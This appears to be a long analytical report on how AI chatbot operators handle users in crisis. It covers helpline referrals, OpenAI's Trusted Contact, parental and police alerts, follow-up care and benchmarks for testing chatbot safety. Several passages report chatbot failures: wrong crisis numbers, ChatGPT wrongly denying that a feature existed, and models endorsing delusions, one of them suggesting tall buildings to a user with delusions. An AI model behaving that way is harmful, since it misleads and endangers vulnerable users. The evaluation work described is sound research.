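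According to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026), 35,529 people aged 15 to 34 died by suicide between the launch and December 2024. The model had projected 39,901, with a 95% confidence interval of 38,924 to 40,878. The difference is 4,372 deaths, or 11.0%. (Some news reports give the wrong ages, including Shastri (2026), in *Young adult suicide rate down 11% over 2.5 years*, which has 15 to 23.)

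A projection of this kind can show that deaths departed from their earlier trend by more than chance would explain, but not why. A figure 11% below the projection also doesn't mean that suicides fell by 11%, because the projection was based on a long rise continuing. If that rise had been about to level off for other reasons, deaths would have been below the projection even without a new phone number.

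The researchers therefore looked for signs that pointed to 988 in particular:

| Comparison | Change in answered calls | Deaths compared with projection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 states with the largest rise in calls, ages 15 to 34 | +146.2% | −18.2% |
| 10 states with the smallest rise in calls, ages 15 to 34 | +23.6% | −10.6% |
| Whole country, ages 65 and over | Not reported | −4.5% |

The difference between the two groups of states is consistent with more calls preventing more deaths. But deaths were 10.6% below projection even where calls had barely increased, and a straight line through the two groups implies that they would be about 9% below projection in a state with no increase in calls. Much of the gap therefore probably had other causes, unless the texts and chats left out of this comparison had a large effect.

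The states may also have differed in other ways. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a researcher at Syracuse University who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that states with high uptake may have been investing more in suicide prevention generally.

Older people use 988 less, so their smaller shortfall in suicides relative to projections supports the hotline explanation, though it also suggests that something else was lowering suicide rates. England didn't launch a comparable line in those years and had no similar decline among young people. American cancer deaths matched their projection, so a general fault in the method is less likely. Leaving the pandemic years out of the model didn't change the result.

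988 likely prevented some deaths, but probably fewer than 4,372. That figure also reflects the combined effect of a new phone number, a publicity effort and a large expansion of services, so it doesn't measure how much one chatbot referral reduces a user's risk.

### A number, a link or a live handoff

Once a user is willing to get help, the operator can make the next step easier.

| Method | What the user has to do | What can go wrong |
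|---|---|---|
| Listed number | Find a phone, dial and start the conversation | The number is out of date or for another country, or the user never dials |
| One-tap link | Tap, then start the conversation | The service is closed, or the link opens a call when the user wanted to text |
| Live handoff | Agree, then carry on typing | A long queue, or a transcript that reaches the counsellor without the user's consent |

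Chatbots often fail to give a correct crisis number. Zuromski and colleagues cite a test of 29 chatbots in which most offered emergency resources but many gave inaccurate details. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, only three of seven chatbots gave a specific number. Two of those three did not give it until two messages after the user had disclosed suicidal thoughts, and they did not include a link to call it.

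One specialist provider, the New Zealand company ThroughLine, maintains an international directory of helplines that other companies can build into their products. It also runs a public version called Find A Helpline. With such a directory, the software can select a service by the user's country, their problem and whether they want to call or type, so the chatbot doesn't have to produce a phone number from memory.

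A one-tap link makes a crisis service easier to contact but doesn't remove people's reluctance to contact it. In the Dutch trial, about two thirds of people chose to leave even though a direct link was on the screen. In ResourceBot's follow-up, only 20% of answers mentioned time or effort, less than half the share that expressed doubt that the service would help.

The link should lead to the kind of contact the person wants. ResourceBot users who were asked to choose between services to call and services to text chose text 81 times and calls 19 times. Among Koko users who received the intervention, 18.5% reported using a crisis text line and 5.2% a suicide hotline. People who confide in a chatbot have already chosen to type, so an operator that offers only a phone number is asking them to switch to calling, which many of them avoid.

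In a live handoff, the chatbot would ask permission, request a counsellor and stay with the user until one joined. With consent, it could pass on a short summary so that the person didn't have to begin again. Some people would refuse, since agreeing to speak to a stranger immediately is a bigger commitment than keeping a phone number. But suppose that, in the invented example at the start of this section, a handoff raised the share of willing users who make contact from 50% to 90%. More users would then make contact than with an ordinary referral, which 25% accept, as long as at least 14% accepted the handoff.

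According to Zuromski and colleagues, some chatbots now let users contact a hotline directly from the chat. No published trial appears to have compared this with a listed number or a link. The nearest evidence comes from two social media studies that Spahn and colleagues reviewed. On the Chinese platform Weibo, researchers used software to find suicidal posts and offered the people who posted them support from counsellors by private message. Of those who responded to the accompanying questionnaire, 52% had never sought help. In Israel, volunteers replied to suicidal posts on a question-and-answer site, and about 70% of the 116 responses were positive. Both studies mostly describe people who answered, so they can't show how many ignored the offer.

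Small obstacles can stop people from reaching a counsellor. On a suicide prevention site in Quebec, many people dropped out when the site asked for personal information before connecting them. A chatbot should therefore ask only for what the counsellor needs to begin, and keep talking with the user if there is a queue.

### Missing data on uptake

Chatbot operators know how often they show a referral, and could count how often users tap a link. Zuromski and colleagues report that click-through figures are not public. No study has examined whether young people use the services that chatbots recommend. The reports that state laws require will count referrals but not the later steps of tapping the link and using the service, where most people are likely to drop out.

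A user may tap a helpline link without going on to speak to a counsellor. To find out how many users reach one, the operator would need the helpline to count contacts that arrive through the chatbot's link. Both could do this using only totals, without identifying anyone, but they would still miss people who note the number and call later from another phone.

### Whether helplines could cope

Better referrals would send more people to services that are already stretched. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that 988 has been receiving more than 600,000 calls, texts and chats a month, more than twice as many as before the launch. About three quarters of call centres reported staff shortages in a 2025 survey. Local centres answer at least 90% of calls in 26 states, but only 62% in the District of Columbia. The rest go to national backup centres, where counsellors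 may know less about services near the caller.

If a chatbot had 100 million weekly users in the United States and 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, the share OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, that would be 150,000 people a week. If 5% of them contacted 988, it would receive about 32,500 extra contacts a month, an increase of roughly 5%. If a live handoff raised the share who contacted 988 to 20%, the increase would be about 20%, and longer queues might cause other callers to give up.

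Operators that profit from these conversations could help pay for the counsellors. Volunteers could also do some of the counselling, since a study of 1,206 calls found no significant difference between their results and those of paid staff. An operator planning a live handoff should at least agree with the helpline how many people it can send at once and what the chatbot will do when no counsellor is free.

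## Bringing in reviewers, relatives and emergency services, and following up

A referral works only if the user acts on it. When they can't or won't, the operator can tell somebody else about the danger. ChatGPT has three arrangements for this:

| Arrangement | Users it covers | What triggers it | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Contact | Adults who chose a contact, if that person accepted | Talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern | That suicide came up |
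| Parental alert | Teenagers with an account linked to a parent's | Signs of acute distress, such as talk of self-harm | The general subject |
| Police referral | Anyone | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | In at least one case, the user's own messages |

In all three, software flags a conversation and a trained person reviews it before anyone outside hears about it.

### How Trusted Contact works

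OpenAI began offering Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user names one other adult, such as a friend or relative, in the settings. ChatGPT sends that person an invitation describing the role, and the feature becomes active only if they accept within a week.

If software later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact, encourages them to reach out to the contact first, and suggests how to begin. A small team of reviewers then examines the situation, which OpenAI aims to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short email, text or in-app message.

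OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* includes a sample message in which the company tells the contact that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way, asks them to reach out, and reassures them that they aren't responsible for keeping the user safe. OpenAI shares none of the conversation. This protects the user's privacy, but the contact can't tell whether the user wishes to be dead or plans to attempt suicide that night, and might wait until morning to call. Saying how urgent the situation is would help and would reveal very little more.

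Warning users first will lead some to call their friend themselves, which is better than an alert, but others may stop typing or remove the contact, which they can do at any time. OpenAI has accepted that risk by promising that no conversation will go to human review under this feature unless the user has seen the warning. Fewer people would probably sign up if the feature could message their contact without their knowledge.

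In Haddon's terms, Trusted Contact is an active measure at first and a passive one later. The user has to set it up, ideally on a calm day, but doesn't have to do anything during a crisis. It covers only suicide, so someone in a delusional spiral who never mentions suicide won't trigger it, even if the person most likely to help is a sister who doubts the delusion.

### Who has a trusted contact

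The feature can't help people who haven't heard of it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), a reporter asked her editor and several other ChatGPT users, and none had seen a notice about it. A colleague opened a new account and saw no mention of it. When she asked about it aloud, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app, and only confirmed that the feature existed after the reporter corrected it.

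OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact didn't yet work in voice conversations, though the company was working on that. It described adoption as good but gave no numbers. It also said ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone typing about suicidal thoughts. That suggestion could easily come too late for the crisis that prompted it, because the contact still has to see and accept the invitation.

The clinicians NPR interviewed saw some value in the idea. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, found the setup simple but thought it might be harder for someone very upset. Her organisation had held focus groups with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide, and the participants wanted to be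 able to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly.

Those people were already in support groups. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, expected people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be more reluctant. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and a trained clinician can help them work out whom to ask. A chatbot's prompt does this poorly, and the most isolated users may have nobody to name.

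Low enrolment would limit the feature more than any error by the reviewers. NPR estimates that over a million people discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week. If 3% of a million users had an active contact, the other 970,000 would get no help from this feature even if detection were perfect.

### What a human reviewer adds

Software can flag harmless text such as a novelist's murder scene or a joke about an exam, so a reviewer can check the surrounding conversation before anyone contacts the user's family. When the concern is possible violence, OpenAI's reviewers also consider patterns in the user's behaviour over time, according to the company's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case to investigators, who assess it against structured criteria.

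Flagged conversations don't arrive at an even rate, so reviewers can fall behind. Suppose a team can check 100 conversations an hour, but 150 arrive in each of two consecutive hours late at night. The team then has a backlog of 100, so the next person in danger waits an hour before anyone starts on their case. An operator that staffs for the average hour will miss its response-time target whenever demand peaks, which may be when help is most urgent. Software could reduce the harm by moving the most dangerous conversations to the front of the queue.

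Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has enough reviewers. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked how many chats the company flags each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each.

### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents who link their account to their child's can't read the conversations, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, but they receive safety notifications in limited situations. When OpenAI described its plans for these notifications, it accepted that some would be false alarms but argued that sending them was better than staying silent. At the time, it was still deciding when to call the police if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent.

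In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections, and extended its parental alerts to cover eating disorders. Lauren Jonas, its head of youth and families, told Engadget that full-time employees review everything flagged before the company alerts a parent, which it aims to do within an hour.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for families, tested the alerts that summer. Its staff posed as teenagers in crisis on accounts linked to a parent's. The results appear in Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026):

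| Accounts | What the testers sent | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new, free accounts | Explicit crisis conversations, lasting from under 5 minutes to an hour | None |
| One paid account, before the launch | 990 prompts over several weeks, 541 of which warranted crisis resources | 2, arriving 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| One paid account, after the launch | 450 prompts, 251 of which warranted crisis resources | 2, each within an hour of testing on the subject |

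The testers concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a teenager's messages are. OpenAI said instead that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less time than that, but others had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts.

The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, because the accounts that produced alerts differed from the new ones in several ways at once, including weeks of crisis messages and a paid subscription, and there were only four alerts in total. Comparing those four alerts with the 792 serious prompts doesn't give a miss rate either, since one alert could cover many messages. But the three-hour requirement is itself a weakness, because a parent who becomes frightened one evening and links the accounts straight away may have no protection during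 the hours that worried them.

The two alerts sent after the launch, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating, didn't include the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger was current. OpenAI didn't repeat either alert, although the testers kept writing about those subjects. Parents could easily mistake the lack of further alerts for a sign that their child had recovered.

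Warnings to parents may be getting faster. In an earlier Common Sense Media test, in November 2025, they took between 24 and more than 48 hours, and some never came. Other products are still quicker. In the organisation's tests of mental health apps designed for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes, and a call is harder to overlook than an email. Character.AI's Parental Insights, launched in 2025, instead sent parents a weekly summary of how long their child had used the app and which characters they had talked to. This might reveal growing dependence but would not help on the night of a crisis.

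### When the parent is the danger

Common Sense Media invented several teenagers for its tests, including a suicidal 14-year-old girl with an abusive father. In one message, the testers warned that the user's father would kill the user if ChatGPT contacted him. The testers counted the lack of an alert as a failure on every test account, but alerting this girl's father might have been worse for her than sending no alert.

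She still needed help from an adult. OpenAI could let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, for reviewers to notify if a parent seemed dangerous. California's SB 1119 partly addresses this problem by letting operators avoid notifying a dangerous parent.

In other cases the family is part of the treatment. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, supported the alerts about eating disorders because one of the most effective treatments for adolescents relies on their parents. She acknowledged that some parents are unhelpful or contribute to the problem. Golin wanted OpenAI to try the alerts with a smaller group first and find out whether teenagers were better off as a result, which the accuracy of the flags alone would not show.

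All of this works only if a parent has linked the accounts, and Golin said most parents don't use such tools. OpenAI told Engadget that it limits alerts to linked accounts, but didn't explain what it would do if it flagged a teenager whose account wasn't linked.

### When OpenAI tells the police

According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI notifies the police when its reviewers find an imminent and credible risk to someone else, but does not automatically report suicidal users, out of respect for their privacy.

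"Imminent" and "credible" are separate tests. A detailed plan for next year might be credible without being imminent, while an angry threat to kill someone within the hour might be the reverse. OpenAI now applies the tests flexibly, because a user planning violence may never tell the chatbot their target, method or timing.

The police can also approach the company first. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) releases user data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury.

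### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In the best-known case of a company failing to tell the police, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user in connection with violence in June 2025. About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some recommended reporting it, but the company's leaders overruled them, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026, the user killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

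Later that month, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not seen the credible and imminent planning that its threshold then required. The shooting came about eight months after the ban, so reviewers could have been right that no attack was imminent and still have missed someone who would later kill.

The ban didn't keep the user off ChatGPT either. After the police released the perpetrator's name, OpenAI discovered a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. Banning someone takes away a tool that might help them plan an attack, but it doesn't alert anyone who could check on them. It can also leave the company unable to see what they do next.

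O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the first account if the company discovered it today. She dated the work on more flexible criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that it began before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to the account before the shooting, but it had already closed the case and didn't reassess it. An operator that lowers its reporting threshold should review the borderline cases it decided not to report under the old one.

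OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter. Fortune (2026) reports that he promised to work with the mayor and the provincial premier to prevent similar attacks. But the changes were voluntary, and The Next Web pointed out that no Canadian law required AI companies to report threats they identify.

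Accounts differ on who made the decision in 2025. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes claims that OpenAI's global affairs team blocked a recommendation to alert the police, which the company denies. British Columbia has also sued in California. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province's attorney general accused OpenAI of refusing to share the perpetrator's chat history. Without that history, outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was. Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack.

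### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. About a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so that is roughly one referral for every five million weekly users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters and no breakdown by country. It also didn't disclose how many referrals led to an arrest.

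OpenAI linked to news reports of two cases as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other concerned a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian government. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in detention, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son, which means he was arrested in June, before the quarter that OpenAI was counting.

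The referral may have saved a child's life, but the case is not over. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Investigators need those replies to see whether the chatbot encouraged him or helped to create a plan. Operators should provide both sides of any conversation they report.

OpenAI plans to publish a safety report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and then another every six months. It hasn't committed to including error rates or the number of referrals by country. In the meantime, it is adding measures that don't involve outsiders. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

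### The risks of sending help by force

A police welfare check can be dangerous, especially for someone who is frightened or psychotic. About a fifth of the people American police shot dead between 2015 and 2024 had shown signs of mental illness, according to The Washington Post's records. That figure doesn't measure the risk of an average welfare check, but it is a reason not to request one routinely when a conversation is flagged, since most flags may be false.

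Crisis lines have more experience with this decision. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who Are at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) examined reports on 491 calls from people whom counsellors judged to be in immediate danger. Even with these callers, counsellors usually didn't need to send emergency services without the caller's collaboration. They did so on 24.6% of the calls, and on 76.4% they got the caller to cooperate in staying safe.

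Those counsellors could ask questions, suggest alternatives and hear how the caller reacted. A reviewer who reads a transcript cannot, so will probably find it harder to tell who needs an ambulance. An operator could therefore have a counsellor join a suicidal user's chat before anyone calls the emergency services, unless the user has already taken an overdose or is about to act.

People can also change what they say when they know they might be reported, an effect researchers call reactivity. Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"*, asked 66 psychotherapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, chiefly being forced into hospital. Many believed that mentioning even mild suicidal thoughts could get them hospitalized. The study included only people who had concealed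 their thoughts, so it can't show how common concealment is.

Chatbot users may be at least as wary. Al-Sibai reported that many people were furious when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that reviewers could report threats against others. Some had presumably chosen a chatbot because they thought nobody else would read what they wrote. They may stop confiding in it or move to an app with no safeguards.

Clear rules can limit this effect. Before a crisis, an operator can explain in plain language what would lead to an alert, who would receive it and what they would learn. If a user asks, "Will you tell anyone?", the chatbot shouldn't promise secrecy. If it is true, the chatbot could say that most conversations about suicidal thoughts are not shared with anyone, and then describe the exceptions.

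A friend whom the user picked in advance is usually the least threatening person to alert, but may be asleep. The police can go to the user's home in the middle of the night, but sending them on a false alarm does far more harm. An operator should alert the least intrusive contact who can still arrive in time, and move on to someone else if that contact doesn't respond. The alert should include a button to confirm that the contact has seen it, so that the operator knows whether to move on.

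### Safety plans and follow-up calls

The danger usually continues after help arrives. Hospitals often send suicidal patients home with a safety plan, a short written list that the patient and a clinician draw up together. It starts with the patient's own warning signs and things they can do alone to get through a crisis. It then lists places and people that offer distraction, friends to ask for help, and professionals to call. The last part covers how to keep pills, guns or other means of suicide out of reach.

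Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) tested such plans in *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care of Suicidal Patients Treated in the Emergency Department*. They followed 1,640 patients from nine American veterans' hospitals. At five, staff helped patients write a plan and then phoned them at least twice to check on their risk, revise the plan and encourage them to attend treatment. The other four provided their usual care.

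| Within six months | Plan and calls | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,186 | 454 |
| Showed suicidal behaviour | 36 (3.03%) | 24 (5.29%) |

The odds of suicidal behaviour were 44% lower with the plan and calls (odds ratio 0.56, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.95). If the programme caused the whole difference, it prevented suicidal behaviour in one of every 44 patients who received it. Patients in the programme also had about twice the odds of attending at least one outpatient mental health appointment.

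The researchers compared hospitals without assigning patients at random, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the result. Nearly nine in ten patients were men. Everyone in the first group got both the plan and the calls, so the study can't separate their effects.

Callers to crisis lines also value being called back. The review by Spahn and colleagues includes a study of 550 people who had received follow-up calls from the American lifeline, 79% of whom said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. The study relied on people's own accounts and had no comparison group, and those who disliked the calls may have been less willing to be interviewed.

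A chatbot could help someone write a safety plan and show it to them again in a later crisis. It can't see whether dangerous pills are still in the house, and it may struggle to notice that the friend named in the plan has moved away. The Stanley study tested safety plans combined with follow-up calls from staff, so it is weak evidence for a plan that a user writes with a chatbot and nobody follows up on. The operator could instead ask the user's permission to pass their details to a crisis centre that makes follow-up calls.

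### Messages that ask for nothing

A lighter form of follow-up is the caring contact, a brief message that expresses concern without asking anything of the recipient. Motto and Bostrom (2001), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention*, studied 843 people who had left hospital after a depressive or suicidal crisis and had refused or abandoned further treatment. Staff sent about half of them a short letter at least four times a year for five years. This group's suicide rate was significantly lower than the other group's during the first two years, but the difference then shrank and had disappeared by the fourteenth year.

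Text messages have produced a more mixed result. Comtois, Kerbrat and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Augmenting Standard Care for Military Personnel With Brief Caring Text Messages for Suicide Prevention*, randomly assigned 658 American soldiers and marines to standard care with or without 11 texts over a year. The texts didn't improve either main outcome (current suicidal thoughts, and incidents that led to hospital admission or medical evacuation). However, 9.0% of the people who got the texts reported a suicide attempt, compared with 14.9% of those who didn't. That was a secondary outcome, so it deserves less weight.

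An operator could send similar messages cheaply. But if the hospital's letters worked, it was because someone seemed to care and to have nothing to gain, whereas a chatbot company gains when a user returns to the app. A warm message from the chatbot might also deepen the dependence that contributed to the crisis. Any such message should come from a named person or service and offer a way to get human help, and it should not invite the user to resume the chat.

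### After a delusional spiral

People coming out of a delusional spiral need different support, because many are ashamed of what they believed and have damaged their relationships or finances. The Human Line Project brings some of them together, along with relatives of people still in a spiral. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian, founded it in 2025 after a family member developed delusions while using a chatbot.

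Other members of a peer support group can describe how convincing the chatbot was without endorsing what it said, which may be easier to accept than a stranger's correction. No trial has tested whether such groups prevent relapse, and the Dutch forum where 12% of users felt worse suggests that peer support needs good moderation. Still, a chatbot that has taken part in a spiral could mention such a group once the user begins to have doubts, since someone who is still convinced would probably take the suggestion as an insult.

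### When the user comes back

Many users will return to the chatbot within hours. If it starts with a fresh context, it could greet someone who was suicidal last night as if nothing had happened. With a record such as OpenAI's safety summaries, it can first check whether the person is still in danger, for example by asking, "Last night you told me you had pills beside the bed. Are they still there?"

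The chatbot should also be honest about any alert. It might write, "A reviewer looked at part of our conversation, and your sister got a message saying that suicide had come up. She didn't see what you wrote." The user may be angry, and the chatbot can accept that without apologising for the decision or denying any part in it. It could then ask whether the sister got in touch and whether that helped. If the user says she made things worse, the operator needs to know before it sends her another message.

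If the earlier conversation involved a delusion, the chatbot shouldn't invite the user to keep investigating it. If the delusion was about the user's neighbours, for example, asking whether the user has slept is safer than asking what the neighbours did next. After weeks of ordinary conversations, the operator can let the record of the earlier one expire, so that a single episode doesn't affect every later reply.

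## Testing severity limits before release

Operators can find out how well many of these measures work before release. They can start the chatbot in a conversation that has already gone wrong and measure what happens next, much as engineers crash a car to measure what happens to the dummy. Starting with an empty chat is less informative, because if the model's conversations seldom go wrong, testers have few chances to see whether it can recover.

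### A crash test for chatbots

The test could have five steps:

1. Collect conversations that have gone wrong in different ways. One user might have described a suicide plan, and another might have heard from the chatbot for 50 messages that the neighbours are spying. Add some that only look dangerous, such as a novelist's scene about an overdose, to catch over-reactions.
2. Load each conversation into the product as users meet it, including the operator's standing instructions, saved memories and detection software.
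3. Continue for about 20 more turns, in which the user refuses help once, changes the subject, and later returns to the danger.
4. Score every reply, and record anything that happens outside the text, such as a pop-up, a switch of model or a handoff.
5. Repeat the test with the severity limits switched off.

The last step shows how much the limits add, since a good result might come from the underlying model alone. Testers also need to run each conversation several times, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time.

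Testers should also vary the starting point, as the AAA Foundation varied speed in its crash tests. They could start the same delusional conversation after 10, 100 and 300 harmful messages. If a chatbot recovers after 10 but not after 300, an average score would not show that limit.

### Who plays the user

Testers can write the user's messages in advance, have a language model play the user, or replay messages from real people.

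| Method | Realism | Control | Can the user react to the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Depends on the writer | High, since every model gets the same messages | No, except through simple branches |
| Simulated user | Moderate, but often too tidy or repetitive | Lower, since conversations diverge | Yes |
| Replay test | High, since the words are real | High, since every model gets the same history | No |

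A fixed script doesn't change with the chatbot's replies, so the chatbot might persuade the user to stay at home and the next message would still announce a visit to the neighbours. Adding branches to the script helps a little. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, for example, the scripted user refused help only after the chatbot offered it.

A simulated user can calm down in response to a calming reply, but may not behave as a person would. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, one simulated user agreed to call 988, then reported being in an ambulance and finally at the hospital, while chatting without a pause. ChatGPT responded positively throughout. A tester who counted the call as a success would have been counting an event made up by the model simulating the user.

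Guarded users are especially hard to simulate. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read 90 simulated conversations and rated how openly each user disclosed suicidal thoughts. Their ratings matched the level the researchers had specified only 36.5% of the time. A chatbot could therefore do well on such a test even if few of the simulated users hid their intentions.

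Replay tests such as *DelusionEval* avoid this problem but can't measure a full recovery, because the tested model's replies never become part of the conversation. Privacy also limits the length of the conversations. Moore and colleagues did not release their longer histories because they couldn't reliably remove identifying details.

The best design may be for testers to replay a real conversation up to the point of danger and then have a simulated user take over. The chatbot would start from a realistic history, and its own replies would affect the rest of the conversation. The simulated user would have to imitate the original user convincingly, so clinicians should check a sample of the simulated continuations.

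### Measuring recovery

Most safety scores are averages over replies or conversations. A crash test also needs measures that depend on the order of events:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Turns until the first protective reply | Count replies up to the first that does what the situation requires, such as checking on safety or correcting a false claim |
| Recovery | Share of conversations with three acceptable replies in a row, the first of them protective |
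| Relapse | Share of recovered conversations in which a harmful reply follows |
| Worst reply | The most severe rating anywhere in the conversation |
| Response to a refusal or change of subject | Share of conversations in which the chatbot still checks on safety or later returns to the offer of help |

Three replies in a row is an arbitrary threshold, so testers should set it before they see any results. They also have to decide how to count conversations that never recover. If a chatbot gives a protective reply at once in 10% of conversations and never in the rest, averaging only the successes makes it appear to recover in a single turn. Reporting the share of all conversations that recover within two, five and ten turns avoids this. A closed conversation should have its own category, since ending the chat stops the harmful replies but doesn't show that the user is safe.

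An invented example shows why the order of replies matters. Two models each continue ten dangerous conversations for ten replies. Model A gives two harmful replies in every conversation, then only safe ones. Model B gives no harmful replies in eight of the conversations, but all its replies in the other two are harmful.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
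| Conversations with any harmful reply | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| First protective reply after a failure | Third reply | Never |
| Conversations that recover | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Longest run of harmful replies | 2 | 10 |

A score based on the failure rate per reply would rate the two models as equal, but which one is safer depends on the kind of harm. In a delusional spiral, each further endorsement may do more damage than the last. If the first harmful reply in a run does 1 unit of damage, the second 2 and so on, Model A's ten runs of two harmful replies cause 30 units in total, and Model B's two runs of ten cause 110. But if a single reply can do the full damage, for example by stating a lethal dose, Model A endangers ten people and Model B only two.

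Very severe replies are hard to rule out because they may be rare. If a model gives none in 200 independent test conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a service with 100,000 such conversations a week might produce 1,500 very severe replies. Testers should therefore run extra tests on the conversations that came closest to producing one.

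### What three public tests score

VERA-MH, Psychosis-Bench and Spiral-Bench all test whole conversations, but each starts with an empty chat.

| | VERA-MH | Psychosis-Bench | Spiral-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Suicide risk | Delusions and the harm they lead to | Sycophancy and delusions |
| User | A model playing 100 characters | 16 fixed scripts | A model playing a trusting "seeker", with 30 opening prompts |
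| Length | Up to 30 turns | 12 turns | 20 turns |
| What the judge rates | Five areas, once per conversation | Three behaviours, turn by turn | Nine behaviours, with their strength |

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from Spring Health, a mental health company. Clinicians set the mix of characters, with 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The test covers five areas: detecting possible risk, confirming it, guiding the user to human care, being supportive, and respecting the limits of an AI. An LLM judge answers up to 35 questions. It checks for the most serious failures in each area first, and moves on to the next area when it finds one.

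VERA-MH's scoring makes a bad score easy to explain, but it doesn't measure timing. A chatbot that asks about suicide on turn 2 could get the same rating for confirming risk as one that waits until turn 28. VERA-MH also doesn't assess pop-ups, timers or handoffs to humans, and it treats every conversation as independent. An operator could add a session limit, a live counsellor and a record of danger in earlier conversations without changing the chatbot's score.

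Belli and colleagues told their simulated users to end the conversation when they expected no more good information, and many left in apparent frustration. Testers could use these departures to study whether firmer replies drive people away. A full evaluation cost about $220 per provider in May 2026, so operators could afford to repeat it after every update.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) introduces Psychosis-Bench. A clinician wrote eight pairs of scripts in which a lonely or curious user gradually develops a delusion and then asks for help acting on it. One script in each pair states the delusion and the harmful intention openly, while the other disguises them as ordinary requests. A judge scores how far each reply confirms the delusion (0 to 2), how far it enables harm (0 to 2), and whether it suggests professional or social support.

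Averaged across the eight models tested, the scores were worse when the danger was implicit:

| Average across models | Explicit scripts | Implicit scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed the delusion (0 to 2) | 0.76 | 1.07 |
| Enabled harm (0 to 2) | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Turns with a suggestion of support, out of 6 | 2.89 | 1.55 |

In one implicit script, the user believed the world was sending signals and wanted "a much higher perspective". Gemini 2.5 Flash called this a natural next step, then recommended tall buildings in London. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the chatbot never suggested support.

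Au Yeung and colleagues also plotted scores for each turn, which comes closer to measuring recovery. Claude Sonnet 4 suggested support early and continued to, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely suggested it, even on the last turn. But the script ends once the user has asked for help acting on the delusion, so testers can't see whether a model that complied would later try to undo the damage.

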